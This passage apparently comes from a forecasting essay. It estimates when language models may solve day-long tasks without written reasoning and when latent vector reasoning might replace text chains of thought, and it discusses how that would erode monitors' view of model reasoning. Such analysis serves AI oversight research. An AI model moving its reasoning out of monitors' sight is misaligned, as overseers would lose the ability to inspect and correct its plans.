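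So far, models' ability to reason without writing out the steps has grown faster than people expected, but vectors have not replaced text early. This would make sense if better pretraining drives the first change and difficult engineering holds back the second. The two probably need separate forecasts.

### Partial erosion and full replacement

In partial erosion, models still write out their reasoning, and need to for their hardest work, but a monitor can no longer count on seeing the reasoning behind tasks of moderate length. This began no later than September 2026. How far it goes depends on how quickly the no-CoT time horizon grows from Astra's 40 minutes. To reach eight hours, a full working day, the horizon has to grow 12-fold, or about 3.6 doublings. At one doubling every 373 days, it would get there in the spring of 2030. If every year brought another 8.6-fold jump like the one from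 GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, it would get there by about the end of 2027.

A reasonable estimate is therefore that models will be able to solve problems that take a person a working day, without writing out their reasoning, sometime between late 2027 and 2030, at least in their strongest subjects, such as competition mathematics. This may take years longer in other subjects, such as the puzzles at which Astra still does badly. If UK AISI's 40-minute figure partly reflects problems that Astra saw in training, the estimate should be later.

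Even then, longer tasks would need text. Until mid-2026, models were becoming relatively more dependent on writing. Astra interrupted that pattern, but one model is not enough to tell whether the pattern has ended.

Full replacement would mean that a leading developer's main models use vectors for long reasoning, notes and messages between agents. Someone would first have to train such a model at frontier scale, show that it does long tasks better than a model that reasons in text, and decide that the advantage is worth the loss of oversight. With so much left to do, full replacement looks unlikely before 2028. If it happens, it seems most plausible between 2028 and 2035, and there is a fair chance that it never happens.

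The range is wide because the outcome depends on a few events that could happen at any time. If one company showed that reasoning in vectors made its agents much faster or more capable, its rivals would have strong reasons to follow within months. That would be the first serious test of the restraint of 2026. AI systems that do much of the research themselves could lead to such a discovery sooner. A binding limit on opaque serial depth could delay it for as long as governments could enforce the limit.

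Developers could also build models that reason in a limited number of vectors, then write down the result before continuing. This would give them some of the speed gain, and agents could keep using text for tool calls, notes and messages to colleagues. A monitor would see a series of conclusions without the reasoning that led to them, which would be less useful than today's chains of thought. But a plan spread over many steps would still have to pass through text, and how much of it people could recognize would depend on how often the model wrote down its conclusions.
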